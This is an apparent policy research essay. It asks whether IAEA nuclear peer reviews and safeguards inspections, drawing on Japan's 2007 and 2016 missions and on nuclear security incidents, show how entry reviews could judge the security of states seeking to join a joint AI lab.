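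The parliamentary inquiry, which published its findings in 2012, found that NISA had known since 2006, a year before the IRRS team arrived, that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima Daiichi site could cut off all electricity there. NISA also knew by then that the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had not prepared for this, but it gave the company no specific instructions to do so.

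The team knew that operators had deceived the regulator. It described falsified data at TEPCO and planned cover-ups of incidents, and praised the government for investigating them. NISA told the team that it had seen no sign of further cover-ups since it improved its inspections. That assurance was fairly weak evidence, since the law restricted when NISA's inspectors could question staff and ask for documents.

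The 2007 IAEA team told Japan that its nuclear regulator was already independent. After the accident, another IAEA team visited Japan and urged it to preserve the regulator's independence in all circumstances. *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (The Japan Times, 2011) wrongly reported that the agency had given the same advice in 2007, which made the earlier mission look more critical than it was.

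### Inspections and severe accidents

The team was much more perceptive about inspections. Japanese law fixed their type and frequency, so NISA could not easily change its program when it learned of a new problem. Inspectors could enter a plant at any time but could inspect it only during periods set by law. Outside those periods, some of their access depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator.

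The team recommended that inspectors have the authority to inspect, interview people and request documents at any time. It also recommended that NISA clarify its power to shut down a plant for poor performance, because the law clearly allowed this only for faulty equipment. Yet the team concluded the same chapter by calling Japan's approach to inspection and enforcement "systematic and robust."

The report was weaker on severe accidents, which are worse than those a plant's design must withstand, such as a loss of electricity that lasts until the fuel melts. The team noted that Japan had no legal requirements for them because the authorities considered preventive measures sufficient. NISA had strongly asked operators to prepare for them, but these preparations were voluntary.

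The team responded by suggesting that NISA "continue to develop" its systematic approach to such accidents. An official could easily have read this as approval of work already under way. The team could have made a recommendation instead, because it based the suggestion on the IAEA's safety requirements, which can support one. It could have done the same with its suggestion about independence, which had the same basis.

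After the Fukushima accident, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan pointed out that the IAEA's 2007 review of Japan had been limited in scope and that the government had still not applied for a follow-up. *The Role of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* (Nicic, 2016) includes a chart of missions up to 2015, which shows follow-ups for France and Australia, among others, but none for Japan.

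### How much blame the 2007 team deserves

The mission was short, it was not a study of tsunami risk, and it could not force Japan to do anything. These limits excuse some of its failures better than others.

The 2007 team already had the main facts about independence and wrote them down, so a lack of time doesn't explain its judgment on that point. The team had six days, compared with nine to 15 for an IRRS mission today. With another week it might have visited a second plant or spoken to more of NISA's junior staff.

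*Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, from the government's own inquiry, describes a real scientific disagreement about tsunami risk. In 2002 a government research body warned that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, which had no record of one. Other experts thought such earthquakes could occur only in certain areas. A government disaster council left the Fukushima scenario out of its 2006 report, and seismologists generally did not expect an earthquake as large as the one in 2011. Foreign regulators on a review mission could not have settled this disagreement in a week.

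However, the team could have asked what would happen if the official view was wrong. TEPCO estimated a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a tsunami higher than the Fukushima Daiichi plant was designed for, and concluded that the risk was not high. But if 15 coastal sites each faced the same independent risk, the chance that at least one would be hit within 40 years would be 1 − 0.9999^600, or about 6 percent. Plants need a plan for events that their designers considered very unlikely, and the team knew that Japanese law did not require one.

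Less than three weeks after four of the mission's reviewers visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant, an earthquake struck it, causing a fire and a radiation leak. The IAEA issued its final report five months later, but none of the 28 recommendations and suggestions dealt with earthquakes or tsunamis. The omission is understandable because the report covered what the team had reviewed in June, but it shows how little other countries could learn from the mission about natural hazards.

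The review team could not change Japanese law, and the government inquiry noted that states can decide for themselves whether to adopt the IAEA's safety standards in national rules. This lack of power fully excuses the team on inspections, where it gave the right advice and Japan ignored it, but it does not excuse the team's finding on independence. After the accident, some governments proposed making reviews compulsory, but this would have helped only with the weaknesses that the team had recognized.

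Even blunt advice on severe accidents might have achieved little. Japan did not change the inspection law even though the team had formally recommended it, and it could have ignored a recommendation on severe accidents too. But blunt advice would have given members of parliament, journalists and other governments something to ask NISA about.

In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the IAEA reviewed how NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, was handling new safety assessments of power plants and reported that the work was "generally consistent with IAEA Safety Standards." Japan abolished NISA later that year. The IAEA's judgment may have been correct, because it covered only one process, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for an endorsement of the whole agency.

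### The 2016 mission finds the same problem

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a more independent body with greater powers. In January 2016, 19 experts from 17 countries spent 12 days reviewing it. The review was much wider in scope than the 2007 mission and included research reactors, fuel plants, radioactive waste and parts of emergency preparedness. Philippe Jamet, who led the team, had given the closing remarks at the 2007 mission as an IAEA official.

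In the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016), the team noted that the 2007 mission had already found the legal framework for inspections too complex, and that the approach "remains essentially the same 9 years later." The team praised Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority for its independence and transparency, and for quickly putting the lessons of the Fukushima accident into the country's rules on natural hazards, severe accidents and emergency preparedness.

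According to Claims Journal, Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said more directly that the earlier mission had raised the inspection issue and Japan had never taken action. Officials rarely admit this in public, and his statement is good evidence that Japan understood the 2007 finding and did not act on it.

The 2016 report shows what the problem meant in practice:

- Inspectors had a legal right of free access only during certain periods. At other times they relied on agreements with the operators.
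- They visited plants almost daily, but outside the legal periods they could make only informal "assessments."
- If they found a problem during an assessment, the NRA's commissioners or senior managers had to approve an inspection before anyone could order the operator to fix it.
- The NRA could not carry out one type of regular inspection until the operator applied for it.
- Unannounced inspections were possible in theory, but the NRA did not carry them out.

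The reviewers also watched inspectors at work in a power plant's control room. The inspectors checked the indicators on their list but paid no attention to the many alarms going off or to what the operators were doing. Reading the written procedures would not have revealed this, because on paper the inspectors had done their job. This is a strong reason for reviewers to watch people work as well as read their manuals.

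The team recommended that the government simplify the inspection system, give inspectors a formal right of free access at any time, and let more junior officials decide when to inspect in response to a problem. It also suggested better training. New inspectors worked under a senior colleague for up to two years, but the formal course for those stationed at a plant lasted only eight days.

### The new inspection law and the 2020 follow-up

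This time Japan acted quickly. Soon after the mission, the NRA set up a study team on inspection reform that included outside experts. It chose to build on the American system, in which inspectors use performance data and judge how much each problem matters for safety. Parliament passed the necessary law on 7 April 2017, 15 months after the mission. The NRA sent staff to the United States for training and then tested the new system in stages over about two years.

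The Japanese government requested a follow-up four months after parliament passed the law, and 12 experts from 11 countries arrived in January 2020. They closed 10 of the 13 recommendations and 12 of the 13 suggestions from 2016, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020). That is 85 percent of the findings, about average for other IRRS hosts.

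Inspections changed substantially. Inspectors now had a legal right to enter facilities at any time, and they had made unannounced inspections during the trial. New inspectors had to complete a two-year training program that included simulator work, then pass an interview with NRA managers.

The team closed the recommendation about inspections before the work was finished, on the basis of progress and confidence. The new system was not due to take full effect until April 2020, three months later, and the NRA had not yet written its detailed annual inspection plans. The team had good reason to be confident because the law had passed and inspectors at the plants were already using the new methods. But closing the recommendation is only evidence that Japan had changed its law and prepared its staff. It doesn't show that the new inspections had made any plant safer.

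### What caused the changes

The inspection reform is a fairly clear case of a mission leading to an improvement. The team identified a specific legal weakness and made a recommendation, the NRA responded to it, and a later team read the new law and asked staff how it worked. But the mission was not the only cause, because the NRA had already recognized the problem in its self-assessment and was planning to simplify the law.

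In January 2016 those plans were still at an early stage, and nobody had begun drafting the legislation. The mission probably sped up the plans by giving the NRA outside support for a change that needed a vote in parliament. The NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, publicly accepted that inspections and staffing needed work. Similar advice had achieved nothing in 2007, when Japan had a different regulator and had not yet had a major accident at a power plant. A mission seems to help most when the host's regulator already wants to improve and needs support to persuade others.

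The accident itself was a much stronger cause of change on the other subjects.

| Weakness | What the 2007 team did | Kind of failure | Main cause of later change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tsunami risk and emergency preparedness | Did not review them | Not looking | The accident |
| NISA's lack of independence | Called NISA effectively independent | Looking and not seeing | The accident, after which Japan created the NRA |
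| No legal requirements for severe accidents | Noted the gap, but only suggested that NISA continue its work | Partly seeing | The accident |
| Limits on inspections | Recommended a right to inspect at any time | Seeing and not being heeded | The accident, the NRA's own plans and the 2016 mission |

These failures have different solutions. A larger team would not have helped with tsunami risk if the subject had stayed outside the review's scope. A right to inspect any site would not have corrected the judgment on independence, because the team had the evidence and misread it. More skeptical reviewers might have done better there, for example by asking when NISA had last refused something the ministry badly wanted. Better reviewers would have made no difference to the inspection law, because the team had already judged it correctly.

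For members of a joint AI lab, the misjudgment of NISA's independence is perhaps the most worrying failure. The members could notice a gap in a review's scope or check whether a candidate had acted on a recommendation, but they would probably believe respected experts who wrongly concluded that a candidate's security agency was independent.

### Security incidents and secret reports

It is much harder for outsiders to find out whether IPPAS missions have failed in similar ways, because there appears to be no case in which a team reviewed a site, attackers later got in, and the government published enough of the report to show what the team had written about the site. In two of the best-known incidents of recent decades, in South Africa and Belgium, the IAEA's experts arrived after the incident.

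In November 2007, two groups of armed men attacked Pelindaba, a South African nuclear site that stored highly enriched uranium. One group got through the electrified fence, reached the emergency control center and shot an employee. The attackers escaped without taking any uranium. IAEA security experts visited the site in January 2008 at the government's invitation. The attack exposed serious weaknesses, but it isn't evidence that the IAEA visit missed them, because the visit came afterward.

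In August 2014 a saboteur drained the lubricating oil from the turbine of Belgium's Doel 4 reactor, and the damage kept the reactor shut for about four months. An employee or contractor was the obvious suspect, but the authorities have not publicly identified a culprit. Belgium hosted an IPPAS mission that November.

Belgium had probably requested the IPPAS mission before the sabotage in August, because these missions take a long time to arrange. The public does not know how closely the team examined Doel's protection against insiders. If Belgian plants tightened their controls on staff afterwards, the sabotage alone would have been enough reason to do so.

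Even a break-in soon after a mission would be weak evidence that the mission had failed. Suppose a country has five nuclear sites, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious security incident every year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. If a very good mission halved the yearly risk at every site, the chance would still be 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22 percent. A decade without incidents would also be weak evidence that the mission had worked, because most such countries would have none even if their missions achieved nothing.

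To learn more from an incident, an outsider would have to know whether the site was within the mission's scope, whether the team noticed the weakness that the attackers used, and whether the host had tried to fix it. The host can answer all three questions but may not want to, especially if the team had warned it.

If the Dutch government had kept secret the IPPAS team's 2012 warning about the research center at Petten, and thieves had then broken in, many people would probably have blamed the reviewers for missing a weakness that they had reported.

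## Whether a review can be credible without inspection rights

The members of a joint AI lab would use an entry review to decide whether to trust a candidate with their secrets. A review is credible to the extent that a favorable report should raise an outsider's confidence that the state is secure. If every candidate would get a favorable report, secure or not, the report has no credibility, even if the reviewers are excellent and every sentence in it is true.

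### How far a favorable report should raise confidence

Suppose the members think there is a 60 percent chance that a candidate is secure, meaning it could keep out the attackers they worry about. Suppose also that secure states pass the review 90 percent of the time, and that insecure states pass 50 percent of the time because they choose which sites the reviewers see and pick their best ones. A candidate that passes then has a (0.60 × 0.90) / (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50), or about 73 percent, chance of being secure. If insecure states passed only 20 percent of the time, that chance would be 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or about 87 percent.

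All these numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the insecure states that pass. The last row of the table assumes the same yearly risk of losing the model weights as the opening ten-member example, 2 percent for a secure state and 20 percent for an insecure one.

| | Insecure states pass 50% of the time | Insecure states pass 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence before the review | 60% | 60% |
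| Confidence after a pass | 73% | 87% |
| Confidence after a failure | 23% | 16% |
| Yearly risk of theft from a state that passed | 6.9% | 4.3% |

Without any review, the yearly risk from this candidate would be 9.2 percent. The better review cuts that by more than half, but the candidate is still over twice as risky as a secure member. To be 95 percent confident that a candidate that passes is secure, the members would need a review that only about 7 percent of insecure states could pass.

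Reducing the number of secure states that fail the review would help much less. If every secure state passed, and insecure states still passed half the time, confidence that a state that passed is secure would rise only from 73 to 75 percent.

The members may also disagree about the candidate before they read the report. If the candidate passes the better review, a government that was 20 percent confident beforehand should be only 53 percent confident, while one that was 60 percent confident should be at 87 percent. The two governments could accept every finding and still reasonably vote differently.

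### The argument for a review by consent

Someone who thinks that a review can be credible without inspection rights might argue as follows:

1. Membership is valuable, so candidates will consent to an intrusive review.
2. A candidate that refuses to show something probably has something to hide.
3. Experienced reviewers can recognize poor security.
4. It is hard to conceal poor security from them.

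If all four claims were true, few insecure states would pass, and a right to inspect would add little. Each is partly true.

### What membership is worth

A candidate would have a much stronger reason to cooperate than an IPPAS host does. It might also have a stronger reason to cheat if it couldn't fix its problems in time.

Suppose membership is worth 100 to a candidate, real improvements cost 30, and faking them costs 5. If real improvements guarantee admission, making them leaves the candidate with 70. Faking them leaves it with 100 × (1 − c) − 5 on average, where c is the chance that the reviewers detect this. Faking is the better choice only if c is below 25 percent. If membership is worth 500, c must be below 5 percent, because the candidate has more to lose. So more valuable membership makes real improvements more attractive to a state that can complete them. A state that cannot finish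 before the deadline has to choose between faking them and giving up, and it would gain on average from faking even if the reviewers had a 90 percent chance of catching it.

A candidate with enough bargaining power could also refuse part of the review and expect the members to admit it anyway. For example, a candidate that makes chips the lab cannot buy elsewhere may be worth more to the members than membership is to the candidate.

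The members also lose much of their leverage once they have shared their secrets. A host that can withdraw its consent to review will keep giving it only as long as that is useful to the host. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) makes this point about the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models before release. Developers give the institute access at their own discretion and can stop at any time.

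### What a refusal means

A well-known argument in economics is that silence reveals bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a box can hold up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them and cannot lie on the label. If the seller labels the box "at least six," buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If there is no label, they should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

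The same reasoning could apply to candidate states. If four states have security scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30 and none accepts a review, the members know only the average, 60. The state with 90 therefore gains by accepting. The other three then average 50, so the state with 70 accepts too. The remaining two average 40, so the state with 50 also accepts. Only the state with 30 has no reason to accept, but the members can infer its score because it is the only one left.

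*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman and a buyer, but only if the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something. This condition matters a great deal for an entry review, because members can draw conclusions from a candidate's refusal to open a data center to reviewers only if they know the data center exists.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists several other assumptions the argument needs. Among them are that disclosure has no downside for the seller, that the seller knows the quality of its own product, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. The first two would often be false for candidate states. Showing a site to foreigners can have downsides even if its security is excellent, and many governments do not know how secure their own sites are.

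A secure state may have honest reasons to refuse a review. The site may hold an ally's secrets, or the reviewers might learn how the host's intelligence services detect spies. As Wasil and colleagues describe, the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it was concerned about proprietary information. Its refusal was not good evidence that it was making such weapons.

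Members learn less from a refusal if secure states often refuse too. Suppose the members are again 60 percent confident that a candidate is secure, and 40 percent of insecure states refuse to open a certain kind of site. If only 10 percent of secure states refuse, the members' confidence after a refusal should fall to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.16), or about 27 percent. If 30 percent of secure states refuse, it should fall only to 53 percent. The members could make refusals more informative by removing reasons a secure state might have to refuse, for example by letting the candidate replace a reviewer it distrusts or cover equipment that belongs to an ally.

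When disclosure is voluntary, those who don't disclose aren't always the ones with the worst results. In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades online. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58 percent of later inspections led to an online grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post them, as the theory predicts. But among those with an A, the better ones disclosed less often than the worse ones, perhaps because they felt they had nothing to prove. A powerful state with a good reputation might treat an entry review the same way.

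People also tend to be too trusting when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. That player earned more if the other guessed high, while the guesser earned more by being accurate. Informed players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. Telling guessers how often players with each number had stayed silent worked fairly well as a remedy, according to the researchers' summary on the policy website VoxEU.

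For years, a joint lab would have too few candidates to compile such statistics. It could at least list all refusals at the front of the report, where ministers would see them.

### How good the reviewers are

Japan's 2007 mission shows that a team of respected experts can misjudge a regulator even when they have the main facts. Reviewers can also have reasons to be lenient. Dranove and Jin discuss bond issuers, which choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. An agency that gives generous ratings may win more business. An IPPAS host doesn't pay its reviewers for a good report, but it approves every team member, and a reviewer known to be harsh may receive fewer invitations.

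Reputation doesn't always keep inspectors strict. Dranove and Jin give the example of garages that test cars' exhaust emissions. Drivers want to pass, so a garage can attract customers by being known as lenient. Many local authorities respond by testing the inspectors anonymously.

A joint lab could test its reviewers in a similar way. A member state could agree to plant faults, such as a dismissed employee's account that still works, at one of its own sites and count how many the team finds. The result would also give the members a rough figure to replace the invented pass rates.

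Suppose a team finds 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60 percent. It would then miss a single serious fault about 40 percent of the time. If a state had three faults and the team had the same independent chance of finding each, it would miss all three only about 6 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). A review like this is quite good at catching states that are careless about everything, but much worse at catching a well-run state with one serious fault, which may be all a thief needs.

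### What a host can hide

Hiding poor security is hard because officials, managers and guards would have to tell the same story, and the documents would have to match it. A host can write a new policy in an afternoon, but it can't easily invent three years of alarm records that agree with the staff rosters and repair bills. A crude deception will probably fail if the review team can ask for records that the host didn't prepare for the visit.

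However, a host that can choose what the team sees does not have to deceive anyone. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, so the salesman reports the most favorable true ones. A two-week mission to a country with many sites is in much the same position as the buyer.

Suppose a state has ten sites, and each is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 for security. On average, the best two will score about 91 and 82. If the state shows only those two, reviewers who take them as typical will estimate the country's average at about 86, although the average for all ten sites is about 50. A reviewer who reasons like Milgrom's skeptical buyer would assume that the hidden sites are no better than the worst one shown. The eight hidden sites would then score between 0 and 82, with an expected average of 41, and the weakest would be expected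 to score about 9.

The members should care most about the weakest site that would hold the lab's secrets. If the candidate has ten data centers but would keep the model weights in only one, the other nine matter much less, and reviewing that one thoroughly is a sensible use of two weeks. But the members would need some assurance that the weights will stay there.

### When advice becomes a test

A state that hosts an IPPAS mission gets better advice by admitting its faults, but a candidate for the lab that admits its faults could be rejected. Giving members the power to reject candidates could therefore make the review less informative.

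Suppose a state knows of ten serious weaknesses, and reviewers find a third of those it doesn't disclose. If it discloses nine on an advisory mission, the report will list nine or ten. If it discloses only three in an admission test, the reviewers will find two or three of the other seven, and the report will list five or six. The same team would report about half as many weaknesses, so the state would look better than it did in the advisory report.

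The state may also stop looking for its own faults. Dranove and Jin review theories in which sellers who must disclose everything they know choose to learn less. A drug company, for instance, might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. A candidate that expects the members to demand the results of every internal security test might cancel the tests, which would make it less secure as well as less open.

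The members could soften this effect by penalizing hidden faults more heavily than admitted ones, by enough to offset the chance that a hidden fault goes unnoticed. If reviewers find one hidden fault in three, a candidate that cares only about its chances of joining gains by admitting a fault only if the penalty for hiding it is more than three times as large. If they find one in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times as large. A penalty that large might mean rejecting a candidate over a fairly small omission, even an honest mistake.

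The other common remedy is to separate the advisers from the judges. An accounting firm that audits a company and also sells it consulting services might lose the consulting contract if its audit is strict. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal that raised doubts about such arrangements, and regulators then barred accounting firms from doing both jobs for the same client.

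Separating the advisers from the judges would let a candidate be open with its advisers, even if it remained guarded with its judges. Its officials could show the advisers every weakness and fix as many as they could before a different team judged the candidate. The members would have to accept never reading the advisers' report, because if they demanded it later, the next candidate would tell its advisers very little.

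The IAEA's safeguards inspections show that the two roles can sometimes be combined. Under the agency's safeguards rules from the 1960s, which appear in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), inspections are meant both to verify compliance and to help states comply. This combination probably works better for safeguards than it would for an entry review, because much of an inspector's evidence consists of records and measurements, which the inspector can assess even if the operator is unwilling to talk.

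### What binding powers add

The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) explains that states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that do not have nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The agreement gives the agency the right and the obligation to carry out its checks. A state may also sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and places.

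| | Invited mission | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of places | The host and the IAEA agree on them in advance | The IAEA chooses, within the limits of the agreement |
| Notice | Months | As little as two hours for some inspections under the Additional Protocol |
| Between visits | Usually nothing until a follow-up mission | Records, regular reports, cameras and seals |
| Serious incident | No duty to tell the review team | The state must report losses of nuclear material |
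| Refusal | Not a breach | Can be a breach, which the Board can refer to the UN Security Council |

A review is more credible if the host doesn't choose which sites the team visits. Suppose three of a country's ten sites have poor security. If the host picks two sites for the team to visit, it can avoid showing a bad one. If the team picks two at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad site is 1 − (7/10 × 6/9), or about 53 percent. If it picks four, the chance is about 83 percent. Random visits might still miss the bad sites, but the host would have to prepare all ten.

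States also have less say over who inspects them under safeguards than over who reviews them in an IPPAS mission. A state can object to a particular safeguards inspector, but if its repeated refusals hinder inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board. An IPPAS host can turn down reviewers without being referred to the Board.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the agency must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting a place the state has not declared, but two hours can be enough for certain inspections at declared facilities, and less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours is enough time for a site to lock a door that should have been locked and call in extra guards, but not to train a computer security team or replace an alarm system.

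"Unannounced" inspections may be less of a surprise than the name suggests. Under East Germany's safeguards agreement, published in the country's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1972), the IAEA had to tell the government, whenever practicable, the general periods in which it planned announced and unannounced inspections. The government might know that inspectors would come in the spring without knowing the day. This is still much better than a date fixed months ahead, because a site would have to conceal any problems all spring.

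Security can decline after a good review. Suppose the members are 87 percent confident that a candidate is secure on the day of the report, and each year 10 percent of secure states become insecure because of budget cuts, careless managers or better attackers. If no insecure state improves, confidence should fall to 0.87 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 63 percent, after three years, which is close to its level before the review.

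Under the rules described in the NPT Briefing Book, states keep records for at least two years and send the agency regular reports. Cameras and seals help inspectors check what happened while they were away. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in START I, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. At certain facilities, according to Wasil and colleagues, each side's inspectors were present around the clock and could inspect any vehicle or container large enough to hold a prohibited item. A later treaty, New START, replaced this continuous monitoring with periodic inspections and data exchanges, possibly because of the cost.

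**A duty to report incidents.** The same safeguards rules require a state to tell the IAEA "without delay" about any unusual incident that causes, or could cause, a loss of nuclear material. It must also report if it has good reason to believe that more material is missing than normal handling would explain. An IPPAS host has no similar duty to its former reviewers. If thieves broke in six months after an excellent report, the governments that had relied on it might never find out.

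A state can break a duty to report, but the duty still matters to an official who discovers a theft. It makes keeping quiet a second offense, when it would otherwise be normal government secrecy, and it gives a colleague who dislikes the cover-up a rule to cite.

A binding agreement makes a refusal easier to interpret, because the refusal can itself be a breach. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, claiming that they were military sites. The IAEA's Board of Governors found the country in breach of its agreement without first having to prove what was inside, and reported the matter to the Security Council.

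### What inspectors with binding powers still miss

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and still ran a secret nuclear weapons program, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had concentrated on the material and sites that Iraq declared. The IAEA responded by strengthening the safeguards system, and in 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which aimed mainly to provide assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

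Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that IAEA inspections then confirmed violations. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty that had no inspections, and defectors revealed the program. In both cases, people with inside knowledge or political motives revealed what formal checks had not. A safe way for a candidate state's own staff to contact the reviewers might therefore help an entry review as much as another week of site visits.

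States also wrote limits into binding inspection powers. Inspectors may not operate a facility or order its staff to perform a particular operation, according to the NPT Briefing Book. A security reviewer with the same restriction could not order a test of the alarms or a guard drill. The agency must also keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. Under the Additional Protocol, a state that cannot give access to a location the agency has picked may offer a nearby one or try to answer the agency's question in another way.

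States can also refuse inspections or leave the agreements that provide for them. Rost points out that the Additional Protocol is voluntary, so the most worrying states can decline the most intrusive inspections. Any party can withdraw from the NPT on 90 days' notice, as North Korea showed in 2003. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. In each case, other governments got a fairly clear warning that something had changed, but the agreement did not keep inspectors in the country.

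Consequences can take a long time too. The Board's resolution against Iran in June 2025 came years after the violations. A delay like that would be especially bad for a joint lab, because a candidate could copy a great deal in a few months.

Safeguards inspectors look for diversion to weapons. They do not judge whether a site's guards could stop a thief, which is the kind of question the lab would ask. The IAEA has no comparable power to inspect physical protection, so there is no record of what a binding security inspection by the agency would have caught. The safeguards record shows that access rights can help, but it is only indirect evidence about security.

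### Consent before the host knows what it will have to show

Binding safeguards, like voluntary reviews, rest on consent, because they bind a state only once it has an agreement in force that contains them. The main difference is when the state consents. A state under safeguards agrees to inspections before it knows which building the inspectors will ask to enter, while an IPPAS host agrees to each site after it has had time to consider what the reviewers would find there.

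An entry review could obtain much of the benefit of inspection rights without a treaty. The candidate could sign terms that let reviewers choose sites from a complete list at short notice, and that end its application if it refuses access to any of them. The reviewers would have no legal power to force entry, but IAEA inspectors can't force entry either. Both rely mainly on the state knowing in advance what will happen if it refuses.

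A review without inspection rights could be fairly credible if the list of sites were complete and the members were willing to reject a candidate that refused access. To check the list, the members would need evidence from sources other than the candidate, such as electricity use, purchase records or their own intelligence reports. The terms would also have to continue after admission, because even a good entry review becomes less informative every year.

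If the candidate chooses the sites, dates and reviewers, a favorable report deserves much less weight, though it may still be useful. In the example at the start of this section, such a report raised confidence from 60 to 73 percent. That could be enough to let a candidate join less sensitive research, but probably not enough to give it the model weights.

### Between invitation and obligation

Governments have tried several arrangements between a purely optional review and a binding inspection. They differ in whether a state must accept a review and in how much control it keeps over the review's content.

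| Arrangement | Must the state host a review? | Who chooses the subject or site? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random reviews, proposed in 2011 | Yes, if its plant was selected | Chance |
| IAEA Action Plan, 2011 | No, but the plan encourages it | The host and the IAEA |
| EU directive, 2009 | Yes, at least every ten years | Largely the host |
| EU amendment, 2014 | Yes, on one topic at least every six years | The member states together |
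| Nuclear security pledge, 2014 | Only as a political promise | Largely the host |

In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano proposed safety reviews of randomly selected nuclear power plants. The reviews would have covered about one reactor in ten over three years, or about 15 a year out of the roughly 440 in operation. A country with ten reactors would have had about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of a visit to at least one of them, and it would not have known which.

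The proposal was dropped during the negotiations. In September 2011 the IAEA's Board approved an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety that strongly encouraged states to host reviews regularly. Each state with nuclear power plants was asked to "voluntarily host" at least one operational safety mission within three years. Some governments, including Germany's, thought the plan too weak, while others stressed that nuclear safety was a national responsibility.

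The plan kept the visits but dropped random selection, which would have made a favorable result more believable. The IAEA was in a weak position to insist because it was asking existing members to accept a new burden with no particular benefit in return. A joint lab could ask for random selection before it admits a state, when the state has the most to gain by agreeing. But this would be hard to justify if the founding members refused to accept the same rule.

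The EU made peer review a legal duty in its 2009 nuclear safety directive. At least once every ten years, each member state must assess its own safety framework and regulator, and invite an international peer review of relevant parts of them. Belgium's two full IRRS missions, for example, took place in 2013 and 2023. States must also report the outcome to the other members and to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can take a state that ignores the duty to the EU's Court of Justice.

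This solves the problem of states that never ask for a mission. It does less to stop hosts from choosing a scope that flatters them, because they still issue the invitation and have considerable influence over what is reviewed. A ten-year deadline is also very long. At the invented rate of decline above, confidence would fall from 87 percent to about 30 percent in that time.

In 2014, after Fukushima, the EU amended the directive to add reviews of a single technical topic at least every six years, starting in 2017. Each country assesses itself on the same topic, and the others review the result. The first round covered the aging of nuclear plants, and the second covered fire protection. Because every country answers the same questions, none can choose a topic that avoids its weaknesses, and reviewers can compare countries directly. A joint lab could do the same fairly easily, for instance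 by reviewing how every member handles departing employees one year and controls remote access the next.

The amendment also requires a state to invite an international review after an accident that requires emergency measures outside the site. All these duties concern safety, so they do not oblige EU members to invite IPPAS missions, which review security.

Nilsson and colleagues suggest civil aviation as another model for nuclear security reviews. Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has carried out mandatory audits of how states oversee aviation safety. Governments accept these audits partly because they have to decide whether to let one another's aircraft land. A joint lab's members would depend on one another at least as much.

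At the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague, 35 countries signed a joint statement, which the IAEA later circulated as INFCIRC/869. They committed to meet the intent of the IAEA's main security recommendations, assess their own security, host peer reviews periodically and act on the results. Other states can join, as China and India later did. Nilsson and colleagues describe wider use of IPPAS missions as one of the commitments.

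The pledge covers the right subject for a joint lab, but it is a political promise, and "periodically" sets no deadline. A signatory that hosts one mission in fifteen years could claim to be complying.

Judging by the number of missions, the pledge seems to have changed fairly little. Nilsson and colleagues counted 74 IPPAS missions by October 2016, an average of 3.6 a year. By the end of 2024 the total had reached 108, so the average after October 2016 was about four a year, although the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted travel for part of that time. The 35 original signatories alone would have needed seven missions a year for each to host one every five years.

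Nilsson and colleagues estimated that a general system of regular reviews would require about 20 missions a year, half in countries with nuclear facilities and half in countries with only strong radioactive sources. The IAEA carried out six missions in 2024.

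## What changes when the subject is AI security

An IPPAS team works from published standards, visits sites that the government licenses, and can draw on a pool of experts whom most hosts will accept. If it returns four years later, it will probably find the same reactors. A review of AI security would have all of these advantages to a lesser degree. It would also face a new problem because an AI model, unlike plutonium, can take part in a theft.

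### Standards for AI security

The five security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) are the closest thing to a common scale. The report defines each level by the attackers a developer could probably stop and roughly what resources those attackers would put into one operation.

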